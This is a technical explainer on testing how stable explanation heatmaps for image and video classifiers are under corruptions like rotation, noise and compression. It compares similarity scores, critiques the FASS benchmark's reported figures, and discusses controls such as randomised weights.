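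This approach works better with raw class scores than with probabilities. If $s_k$ is the raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability, the slope of the probability for class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum depends on which classes are currently likely. On the clean clip, the map shows what favours pouring over several unlikely alternatives, but once washing has nearly all the probability, it shows what favours pouring over washing. The map can therefore change even if the slopes of all the raw scores stay the same.

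Grad-CAM can also return a blank map for a class that the model now rejects, because it discards negative values. Some similarity scores are undefined for blank maps, so the tester should decide how to count these cases before running the test.

### Dividing by the change in the prediction

Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour does, and they built this into their scores. Their Relative Output Stability compares the explanation $e_x$ of an input with the explanations of slightly altered copies $x'$ that keep the same class:

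$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

Here $h$ gives the raw class scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stable explanations. There are two related scores, one that divides by the change in the input and one that divides by the change in the model's internal layers.

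The study compared six explanation methods and a random control on three tables of personal data, covering credit, bail and income. It took 100 people's records from each table and made 50 slightly altered copies of each record. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable when the change in the explanation was divided by the change in the model's internal layers or output.

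The score suits short tables better than video. It divides the change in each attribution by its value on the clean input, so a pixel whose attribution rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101 counts as a hundredfold change. An attribution map for a video can have millions of values close to zero, and they could dominate the result.

The choice of divisor can also reverse a conclusion. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examines adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to mislead it. This training made gradient maps more stable relative to the change in the input but could make them less stable relative to the change in the output, possibly because it also steadies the output. Suppose training reduces the change in the map from 0.4 to 0.3 and the change in the output from 2.0 to 1.0. The ratio of map change to output change then rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though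 the map changes less.

In the extreme case, where the output doesn't change at all, a map change of 0.05 gives a score of 50,000 if $\epsilon$ is 0.000001. Testers who use a ratio should therefore also report the map change and the output change.

### Moving the map with the picture

Some corruptions move the picture, so even a correct map can fail a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the map for the clean frame. Suppose the clean map highlights a square 20 pixels wide on a jug. The camera jolts, the picture moves 20 pixels to the right, and the new map highlights the same part of the jug. The explanation hasn't changed, but the two squares share no pixels, so their overlap is 0.

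Alignment corrects this by shifting the clean map the same way as the picture. If $T$ is the shift and $A(x)$ is the map for frame $x$, the tester compares $A(Tx)$ with $T\,A(x)$ instead of with $A(x)$. In the example, the overlap becomes 1.

Comparing maps without aligning them first favours coarse maps. Suppose a coarse map highlights a patch 64 pixels wide that also follows the jug exactly. After the same shift, the old and new patches share 44 of the 84 columns they cover together, so their overlap is 0.52, compared with 0 for the finer map. The coarse method looks much more stable, although both maps followed the jug equally well.

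Shifting a frame moves part of the picture out at one edge and brings new content in at the other. A horizontal shift of 20 pixels leaves 204 of 224 columns in common, so the tester should compare the explanations only on those columns. If the empty strip is filled with black, it may receive attribution, so the share of the map that falls there is worth reporting separately.

Shaky video needs a separate shift for every frame. If the shake is real, the tester has to estimate these shifts from the frames, not the maps, because choosing the shift that makes two maps match best could hide a real change, such as attribution moving from the stream to the jug.

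Rotation moves most pixels to positions between grid points, so the software has to blend neighbouring values. This blending can damage a finely speckled gradient map even if the explanation hasn't changed. A tester can estimate the damage by rotating a clean map by 15 degrees and back, then comparing it with the original.

### Stability over a range of strengths

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, combined alignment with a ratio. From 500 ImageNet photographs, they used only those the model classified correctly, which left 391 for their main network, a ResNet-50. They changed each photograph in six ways. Changes in brightness, hue and saturation should not alter the explanation map. Rotation, scaling and shifting should move the map with the picture, so they aligned the maps and compared only the area that both pictures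 shared.

Each change was applied over a range of strengths, set so that the average probability of the correct class fell by about 10% at one end or the other. The ranges were −18 to 18 degrees for rotation, −6% to 6% of the picture for shifts, and −95 to 95 for brightness.

At each strength $m$, they recorded the probability $p(m)$ of the correct class and the correlation $r(m)$ between the two maps, which is 1 when the maps match perfectly. They raised the whole probability curve so that it also started at 1 for the unchanged picture. The score is the area under the correlation curve divided by the area under the probability curve:

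$$S = \frac{\int_M^N r(m)\,dm}{\int_M^N \big(p(m) + 1 - p(0)\big)\,dm}$$

A score below 1 means that the explanation declined more than the prediction. These are the ResNet-50 results for eight methods, including three versions of LRP that use different rules:

| Method | Rotation | Scale | Shift | Brightness | Hue | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.246 | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 |
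| Input × gradient | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.245 | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.209 | 0.229 | 0.327 | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.819 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 |
| Deconvolution | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.975 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.532 | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.832 |
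| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.662 | 1.006 | 0.972 |

Most explanations declined more than the predictions did. Rotation, scaling and shifting disturbed the maps more than the colour changes did, even after alignment. The only exception in the table is EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, which did worse on brightness than on any of those three. Part of the damage from rotation and scaling may come from blending pixels, and Tětková and Hansen don't report a check for this.

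Training on more varied pictures made almost no difference. Two other networks, VGG16 and a small EfficientNetV2, showed similar tendencies.

Dividing by the probability barely changed the scores in this study. The average probability fell by only about 10% even at the worse end of each range, so the divisor must have been close to 1. The gradient's rotation score of 0.127 therefore means an average correlation of roughly 0.12. Stronger corruption would make the divisor matter more and the ratio harder to interpret. If heavy compression cut both areas to 0.5, the ratio would be 1, the same as if nothing had changed. Plotting both curves avoids this problem.

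High stability scores also need careful interpretation. Guided Backpropagation was the most stable method under rotation, but it did poorly when Tětková and Hansen blacked out the pixels it rated most important and measured how far the probability fell. All three LRP versions did well on that test.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues later repeated the experiment on pictures of barley grains with two kinds of defect (*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, 2024). The results were similar, with EpsilonPlusFlat and Deconvolution doing best. The team left out misclassified pictures because altering them may raise the probability of the right answer, and the ratio then no longer has a clear meaning.

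### The FASS benchmark

The largest test built around the same-class filter is the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar. It covers four explanation methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME, and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling gradients. It tests them on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one transformer (ViT-B/16).

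The researchers used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which they enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224. They also used 40,000 ImageNet photographs and up to 30,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects.

They applied five corruptions, each at a single strength:

- rotation by 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- brightness multiplied by 1.5
- Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.15$
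- JPEG compression at quality 40

The FASS score averages three measures of similarity between the clean and corrupted maps, and higher is better. These are the main results, averaged over networks and corruptions:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
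| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that Grad-CAM is the most stable method, that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network, and that geometric changes disturb maps more than changes in brightness or noise. They also report retention separately, so readers can check how much data each score is based on.

### Problems with the FASS figures

The paper reports an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet across networks and corruptions, but this can't be an average over all five corruptions. The highest retention it gives for any network and dataset is 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for shifts, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG, and even these maxima average only 40.8%.

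Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar give the figures for each network in an appendix, and these explain the discrepancy. Averaged over the four networks, they are:

| Dataset | Rotation | Shift | Brightness | Noise | JPEG | Average of all five | Stated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 71.2% | under 0.1% | about 25% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | about 0.2% | about 2.3% | 20.0% | under 0.1% | about 11% | 11.5% |
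| COCO | 57.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 76.1% | about 3% | about 27% | 28.9% |

The ImageNet figure of 63.3% is the average for rotation and noise alone. The paper's average retention for rotation, 30.9%, matches the appendix only if ImageNet is counted as zero. The correct average is 49.3%.

In 32 of the 60 combinations of dataset, network and corruption, retention is under 0.1%, which means fewer than 40 images even on ImageNet. This contradicts the paper's statement that the smallest retained set has 553 pairs. Each of the 32 combinations counts as much in the appendix averages as one with 28,000 images.

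FASS reports that a ResNet-50 changed its answer on more than 99.9% of ImageNet photographs when they were made 1.5 times brighter, and that JPEG compression at quality 40 had the same effect. Both results are hard to believe. Making a picture 1.5 times brighter raises no pixel by more than 85 on a scale of 0 to 255. Tětková and Hansen changed brightness by up to 95, and their ResNet-50 lost only about a tenth of its average probability at the worse end of the range. Quality 40 is also milder compression than the mildest level Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar use, which is quality 15.

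Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black border left by a shift may explain why so few predictions stayed the same after shifts. But rotation also leaves black corners, and 58.8% of the ResNet-50 predictions did not change after it. An image-processing error seems more likely than such extreme sensitivity to shifts. Such an error would undermine the claim that up to 99% of unfiltered pairs have changed predictions, because that claim depends on these figures.

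On COCO, it is also unclear what "predicted class" means. The researchers gave each network a new output layer for the 80 COCO categories but didn't train the networks on COCO. If the new layer started with random weights, as is usual, its classes are arbitrary mixtures of image features. Retention then doesn't measure whether the network still recognises a bicycle, and the maps explain an arbitrary score. An untrained layer might also give many pictures the same label, which could be why ResNet-50 kept its class after rotation on 88.1% of COCO images, compared with 58.8% on ImageNet.

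The stability scores have inconsistencies too. Grad-CAM's ImageNet average is 0.722, but the text puts the lowest of the four networks at 0.790. The appendix gives an average of 0.811. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also publish an overall Grad-CAM average of 0.718 across the three datasets, which agrees with the appendix. The appendix is therefore probably the better guide, and it allows a separate look at the two corruptions with reasonable retention on ImageNet:

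| Method | Main paper | Appendix, all five | Appendix, rotation | Appendix, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.878 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.530 | 0.479 | 0.666 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.497 | 0.477 | 0.585 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.423 | 0.393 | 0.500 |

The rotation scores are hard to interpret because neither the paper nor its appendix describes any alignment, though the paper notes that rotation and shifts break the pixel-by-pixel match between maps. Gajjar's project page, *FASS.app*, lists a step that aligns the clean and corrupted inputs, so it isn't clear whether the researchers corrected for the mismatch. Without alignment, a 15-degree rotation would leave a point 80 pixels from the centre about 21 pixels out of place. That would worsen the scores for Integrated Gradients much more than those for Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM uses a 7 by 7 grid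 with cells 32 pixels wide.

The noise results don't have this problem because noise doesn't move the picture. On ImageNet, all four networks had noise retention between 70% and 73%, and every method was scored on the same retained images. Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients, 0.878 to 0.666, is therefore the most dependable comparison in the benchmark. Grad-CAM also came first for every other combination of network and dataset under noise, and for every combination under rotation. Its coarse grid may explain much of this advantage.

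The claim that geometric changes do more damage is less well supported. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered the scores for Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP slightly more than rotation did. Tětková and Hansen provide better evidence for it because they aligned their maps.

The appendix results also weaken the conclusion that stability depends mainly on the explanation method. With ImageNet noise, ViT-B/16 had the most stable maps of the four networks under Integrated Gradients (0.768) and the least stable under Grad-CAM (0.822). This reversal is consistent with Elangovan and Ting's argument that stability depends on the model and the method together, although stability still differs more between methods than between networks.

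### When only the easiest clips remain

Even when the figures are reliable, the same-class filter can hide a decline. Suppose a tester adds compression to 1,000 kitchen clips. At severity 3, the model keeps its answer on 700 clips, and the maps for those clips have an average similarity of 0.70 to the clean maps. At severity 5, it keeps its answer on only 300, and the average similarity is 0.72. The explanations seem to become slightly more stable as the footage gets worse.

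The picture changes if the tester looks up how those 300 clips scored at severity 3. In this invented example, all 300 were among the earlier 700:

| Clips | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All clips that keep their class | 0.70 (700 clips) | 0.72 (300 clips) |
| The 300 that keep it at both severities | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The 400 that keep it only at severity 3 | 0.625 | filtered out |

For the same 300 clips, similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.72. The overall average rose only because the filter had removed the 400 clips with less stable maps. This is survivor bias, since the remaining clips differ from those removed. The bias can also work in the other direction, as in the Quantus tutorial, where the voided images had the more stable maps.

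Survivor bias doesn't affect a comparison of explanation methods on one model at one severity, because the filter depends only on the model's predictions and so every method is tested on the same clips. It can affect comparisons between severities, corruptions or models. In FASS, ConvNeXt-Tiny predicted the same class after rotation for 68.3% of ImageNet photographs, and ViT-B/16 did so for 35.7%. As few as 4% of all the photographs could be in both groups, so the models' Grad-CAM scores of 0.779 and 0.762 may come from largely different photographs.

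One solution is to score only the clips whose predicted class stays the same in every condition being compared. A change in score then can't come from scoring different clips. But this common set shrinks with each added severity or model, leaving the easiest footage. It excludes the clips needed to understand why the kitchen camera fails at night.

It is therefore best to combine the filter with maps for the original class, the one the model predicted for the clean clip. For each severity, the tester can report retention, similarity on the common set, and similarity on all 1,000 clips using those maps. The tester should also report the average fall in the raw score for that class, as a separate number and not as a divisor. If similarity falls over the full 1,000 clips but stays steady on the common set, the decline is concentrated in clips where the model changed its answer at some severity,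 and the tester should check the model before blaming the explanation method.

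## Measuring how far an explanation has moved

For each clip, the tester has a map $A$ from the clean version and a map $B$ from the corrupted version, and needs a number for the difference between them. Common scores can give conflicting results for the same pair. Suppose the maps are 4 by 4 pixels. In the clean map, a 2 by 2 block at the left end of the middle two rows has value 1, and every other pixel is 0. In the corrupted map, the block has moved right by either one pixel or two, and after a two-pixel move it no longer overlaps its old position.

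| Score | Identical maps | Moved one pixel | Moved two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0 | 2 | 2.83 |
| SSIM, one window over the whole grid | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Top-4 overlap | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 |
| Movement of the centre of mass | 0 | 1 pixel | 2 pixels |
| Convolution density agreement | 1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

If the picture itself moved by the same amount, aligning the maps first brings every score back to the value for identical maps.

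### Comparing every pixel

Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences between the maps:

$$\lVert A-B\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (A_i-B_i)^2}$$

When the block moves one pixel, two pixels go dark and two light up, so the distance is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. When it moves two pixels, eight pixels change, and the distance is 2.83. On a larger grid, the distance would still be 2.83 if the block moved to the opposite corner, so the score doesn't distinguish a small shift from a move to a completely different location. The score also depends on the maps' units, so multiplying both maps by 10 makes the distance ten times as large.

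SSIM, which the severity tests used to compare pictures, also works on maps. In each small window it compares the averages $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}$$

The tiny constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar first rescale each map to the range 0 to 1, then use windows of 11 by 11 pixels.

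SSIM can greatly overstate the similarity of sparse maps, because a window in which both maps are blank gets the maximum score of 1. Suppose two 224 by 224 maps each have one bright patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and the patches are far apart. Only about 3.6% of the windows touch either patch, so the average SSIM is at least 0.96 even though the maps highlight different regions.

Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and then correlates the ranks $r_i$ and $s_i$ of the two maps:

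$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Ranking the pixels makes their units irrelevant, which helps when comparing methods, but the order of thousands of nearly blank pixels then counts as much as the order of the bright ones.

The correlation also depends on how ties are handled. In the block example, all the dark pixels are tied, and giving them their average rank produces the table's correlation of 0.33 for the one-pixel move. FASS ranks pixels by sorting twice, which gives tied pixels different ranks. If the software breaks ties by position in the grid, the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.57 for the one-pixel move and from −0.33 to 0.25 for the two-pixel move. LIME and Grad-CAM both produce many ties, because LIME gives every pixel in a region the same value and Grad-CAM sets many pixels to zero.

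FASS also rescales the correlation to $(\rho+1)/2$, so a random ordering scores 0.5, as the FASS supplement notes. The published component scores add up to the published totals only if they are rescaled values, so LIME's 0.582 on ImageNet corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.16, and Integrated Gradients' 0.603 to about 0.21. LIME's correlation is weak, although the paper describes its ranking as comparatively well preserved.

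### Comparing the important parts

Top-k overlap keeps only the $k$ highest pixels of each map:

$$J_k = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(A)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(B)|}{|\mathrm{top}_k(A)\cup \mathrm{top}_k(B)|}$$

With $k=4$, the two blocks share two of the six pixels they cover together, which gives 2/6. Some papers divide the number of shared pixels by $k$ instead, which gives 2/4 for the same maps, so a report should state which formula it uses.

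Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used the second version with $k=1{,}000$ on 512 ImageNet photographs. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. For all three gradient-based methods they tested, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the maps didn't change much. Top-k overlap can therefore fall sharply even when a viewer would hardly notice a change in the map.

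A method with a random component, such as LIME or RISE, may not rank low-scoring pixels reliably even on a clean picture. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) uses the variation in a method's scores to find how many of the top-ranked pixels are in a reliable order. That number is a sensible upper limit for $k$.

The centre of mass is the average position $p$ of the map, weighted by importance:

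$$C(A) = \frac{\sum_p A_p\,p}{\sum_p A_p}$$

The score is the distance between $C(A)$ and $C(B)$, in pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues compared three measures, and this one agreed best with how much the maps seemed to have changed. It needs non-negative values, and it misses any change that leaves the centre in the same place. If a patch on the jug splits into two equal patches, one on each side of the jug and the same distance from it, the centre stays on the jug.

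A faint background also makes movement look smaller than it is. Suppose a patch of 20 by 20 pixels has value 1 and every other pixel on a 224 by 224 map has value 0.01. Moving the patch 20 pixels shifts the centre by only about 9 pixels, because the background values add up to more than the patch values. Setting low values to zero first avoids this, but the tester should use the same cutoff for both maps.

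Rank-biased overlap compares ranked lists of regions instead of pixels. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, divide the clean image into regions, keep those regions for every corrupted copy, and rank them by their average value in the map. If $R_d$ and $S_d$ are the top $d$ regions in the two lists, then

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|R_d\cap S_d|}{d}$$

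They set $p=0.9$, which gives the top of the list the most weight. Swapping the first two regions lowers the score from 1 to 0.90, while swapping the tenth and eleventh lowers it only to 0.996. The score doesn't depend on how close the regions' values were, so swapping two nearly equal regions at the top lowers it as much as swapping two with very different values. It also doesn't depend on whether the new top region is next to the old one. With few regions, the sum needs a correction, because two identical lists of ten regions score only 0.65 if the sum stops at the tenth.

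Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, argue that maps should count as similar when they highlight neighbouring pixels. Their convolution density agreement has three steps:

1. Replace each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 pixels around it.
2. Divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1.
3. Subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the two results from 1.

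The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two distributions are. For distributions $D_A$ and $D_B$ with average $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_i D_{A,i}\log_2\frac{D_{A,i}}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i D_{B,i}\log_2\frac{D_{B,i}}{M_i}$$

The score runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The one-pixel move scores 0.87 with the smoothing step and would score 0.5 without it.

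On a full-size map, 3 by 3 smoothing only compensates for movements of a pixel or two, so tolerating larger movements requires a larger window. The score is also uninformative for dense maps. Two unrelated maps filled with random values between 0 and 1 would score about 0.99, because both are nearly flat after smoothing.

### Searching for the worst nearby change

The scores so far compare one clean map with one corrupted map. The local Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity search for the worst case among many small changes to the input. For inputs $x'$ within a distance $r$ of $x$, with map $\Phi(x)$,

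$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert \Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert \Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\rVert$$

The Lipschitz ratio divides the change in the explanation map by the change in the input, while maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map itself. If the input changes by at most $r$, maximum sensitivity can't exceed $r$ times the largest Lipschitz ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for that ratio with up to 200 runs of the explanation method per input, or 40 for slow methods such as LIME. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) prefer maximum sensitivity because random sampling estimates it reliably. Either estimate can only grow as the search continues, so a report should state the number of samples.

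Neither score has a natural pass mark, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use theirs only to compare methods. Subhash and colleagues point out that even this is difficult because different methods produce maps with different ranges. Relative Input Stability, one of the ratios Agarwal and colleagues proposed, corrects for scale. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity do not correct for scale.

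These searches suit tests with slight random noise better than tests with realistic corruption. Compression at a given CRF produces one corrupted clip, so there is nothing to search. Dividing by the change in the input can also mislead. In the severity example, the noise and the slight dimming had the same PSNR, so they are equally far from the clean frame and the Lipschitz ratio treats them as equally strong.

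### Matching the score to the target quantity

A score should preserve the information in a map that is meaningful for the method that produced it. Rank correlation discards how much each pixel contributes in an Integrated Gradients map, but a score can safely ignore the overall level of a RISE map.

| Target quantity | Suitable score | How to prepare the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Local slope (plain gradient) | Spearman correlation | Keep the signs; average over small blocks if pixel noise dominates |
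| Share of a score (Integrated Gradients, Shapley, LRP) | Euclidean distance | Keep signs and units; add up the shares in fixed regions |
| Evidence per cell (Grad-CAM) | Spearman correlation, movement of the centre | Compare the original grids before enlarging them |
| Fall in score when a patch disappears (occlusion) | Euclidean distance | Use the same patches and fill |
| Region weights (LIME) | Rank-biased overlap | Fix the regions on the clean clip; note when top weights are nearly equal |
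| Average score when visible (RISE) | Spearman correlation | Use the same random masks |
| Sufficient region or set of frames (SEAMS, frame subsets) | Overlap, plus the change in size | Measure the overlap between two clean runs first |

The table omits SSIM and convolution density agreement because they mainly measure whether two heatmaps look alike. That is useful when a person will compare the heatmaps by eye, but a good score doesn't mean the map is right. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) compared maps for clean and adversarially altered images and found that top-1,000 overlap was unrelated to how faithful the maps were.

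### Flicker and real movement

Video adds comparisons between neighbouring frames. Solopova and colleagues turn each map into a mask of highlighted pixels $M_i$ and report three scores. The first is the average overlap (shared area over combined area) between neighbouring frames. The second is a temporal consistency score, and the third is a region persistence index based on the centre $C_i$ of each mask. For $N$ frames of width $W$ and height $H$, they are

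$$\mathrm{TCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|M_i|}{W H}, \qquad \mathrm{RPI} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{W^2+H^2}}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\lVert C_i-C_{i-1}\rVert$$

The region persistence index measures movement so, despite its name, lower values mean steadier maps. Even small values can mean a lot of movement. A typical result of 0.0255, in frames of 924 by 924 pixels, means the centre moved about 33 pixels from one frame to the next.

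The temporal consistency formula gives the average share of the picture that is highlighted, without comparing frames. A map that jumps between the left and right halves scores 0.5, the same as a map that stays on the left half.

On deepfakes, the motion classifier scored 0.86 for temporal consistency and the appearance classifier 0.43, which Solopova and colleagues read as an advantage for the motion maps. Under the printed formula, however, these scores mean that the motion maps highlighted 86% of the picture and the appearance maps 43%. Two independently placed masks that each cover a share $a$ of the picture overlap by about $a/(2-a)$. The motion maps would therefore overlap by 0.76 by chance, almost the same as their measured frame-to-frame overlap of 0.763. The appearance maps would overlap by 0.27 by chance, but their measured overlap was 0.823, so they seem to be much steadier than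 the motion maps.

Frame-to-frame scores also penalise a map for following a moving object. Suppose someone carries the jug across the kitchen at 4 pixels per frame for 16 frames, and the map for the clean clip follows it exactly. The table shows four possible maps for the corrupted clip, with distances in pixels, averaged over the clip.

| Map for the corrupted clip | Movement between frames | Movement relative to the jug | Distance from the clean map |
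|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the jug | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays where it was in the first frame | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Stays 5 pixels to the left of the jug | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Jumps between 5 pixels left and 5 pixels right of the jug | about 10 | 10 | 5 |

The frozen map looks best in the first column. The second column measures flicker by moving each map along with the jug before comparing it with the next one. The third column measures how much the corruption changed each map. A tester needs both the second and third columns, because the last two maps are equally far from the clean map but only one of them flickers. A tester should also report the clean clip's flicker, since a map may flicker even on uncorrupted video.

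In *Instant Video Models*, Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) make the same separation for the outputs of vision models. They train models to minimize the error in each frame plus $\lambda$ times the change between frames. They prove that the correct outputs minimize this sum when $\lambda$ is below 1/2, but that repeating the first output minimizes it when $\lambda$ exceeds the number of frames minus one. A combined score for maps has the same weakness. In the jug example, the frozen map scores better than the correct one once $\lambda$ exceeds 8.

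Maps that are coarse in time also look free of flicker. When a 3D network produces two maps for 16 frames and the software copies each one eight times, 14 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring frames have identical maps, whatever the model did.

### Why coarse maps score well

Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid, which software enlarges into a map of 50,176 values. Only 49 of these values are independent, and each original cell averages over a large part of the picture. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this grid filters out small changes.

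Averaging explanation maps over blocks of pixels can greatly raise the correlation between the clean and corrupted maps. Suppose a fine map consists of a signal that is constant within each block of 32 by 32 pixels, plus pixel noise with a standard deviation three times the signal's. If the noise is independent between the clean and corrupted maps, their correlation is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. Averaging each block cuts the noise by a factor of 32 and raises the correlation to 0.99, even though the explanation method and the model are the same.

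How much a coarse map benefits depends on the score. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's rescaled Spearman score was 0.966, but its top-100 overlap was 0.314. FASS counts three colour values per pixel, so the top 100 values cover about 33 pixels if each pixel's three values are identical. Those pixels lie around the peak of the strongest cell. If a neighbouring cell becomes slightly stronger, the overlap can drop to zero while the rest of the map hardly changes.

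To compare methods fairly, a tester can average every map down to the coarsest grid in the test, score them all at that resolution, and report the full-resolution scores separately. If Integrated Gradients matches Grad-CAM at 7 by 7, then Grad-CAM's lead at full resolution came from its coarser maps.

Smoothing can be legitimate, though. Yeh and colleagues showed that averaging a method's maps over nearby inputs lowers its maximum sensitivity and, under certain conditions, also makes the maps better at predicting how the model responds to changes. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that a smoothed map describes the model's behaviour around the input, not exactly at it.

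### Controls for empty stability

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant map has the lowest possible sensitivity, even though it contains no information. It also has a Euclidean distance of 0 and an SSIM of 1. Spearman correlation is undefined for a constant map, but software that breaks ties by position will return 1.

A centre-weighted map, with the same bright spot fading towards the edges for every clip, is harder to catch. It gets a perfect result on every score under noise, darkness or compression. It can look sensible because people tend to film things in the middle of the frame. Camera shake exposes it because the spot stays still when the picture moves, so the score falls after alignment.

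Running an edge detector on the clean and corrupted frames shows how much a map changes just because the picture changed. If a method's scores rise and fall with the edge detector's across corruptions, its maps may mostly show edges.

The strongest control is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones, because a map that depends on what the model learned should then change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this to Inception v3 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, working block by block from the output down to the input and comparing each new map with the original. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, while Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the pictures, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

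The result also depends on the score. When researchers randomized the top layers, the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost immediately if they kept the signs, but stayed high if they took absolute values. The method multiplies by the input, so the outline of the bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM passed the test, yet its SSIM stayed as high as Guided Backpropagation's. High SSIM between two coarse maps is therefore weak evidence that they explain the same thing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) similarly found that rank correlation fell faster than ordinary correlation when the final layer was randomized.

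The tester can also compare explanations of the clean and degraded clips on a network with random weights, explaining the same class in both. If Grad-CAM's clean and compressed maps have a similarity of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.86 on the random one, nearly all of that stability comes from the picture, the architecture and the maps' coarse grid rather than from what the model learned.

A score that combines stability with sensitivity to the prediction still needs controls. Sarkar and colleagues multiply a method's typical rank-biased overlap when the class stays the same by how well that overlap distinguishes changed classes from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is chance. A constant map scores $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which is higher than the $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ scored by a map that has an overlap of 0.6 and distinguishes class changes fairly well, at 0.7.

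Comparing maps from different clips is an extra check that takes little computation. Let $s$ be the average similarity between the clean and corrupted maps of the same clip, and $s_0$ the average similarity between maps of unrelated clips. Then $(s-s_0)/(1-s_0)$ is the share of the possible improvement over $s_0$ that the method achieves. A coarse method with $s=0.85$ and $s_0=0.80$ scores 0.25, while a finer one with $s=0.55$ and $s_0=0.05$ scores 0.53. If a method produces the same constant or centre-weighted map for every clip, $s$ and $s_0$ are both 1, so its maps can't be used to tell clips apart.

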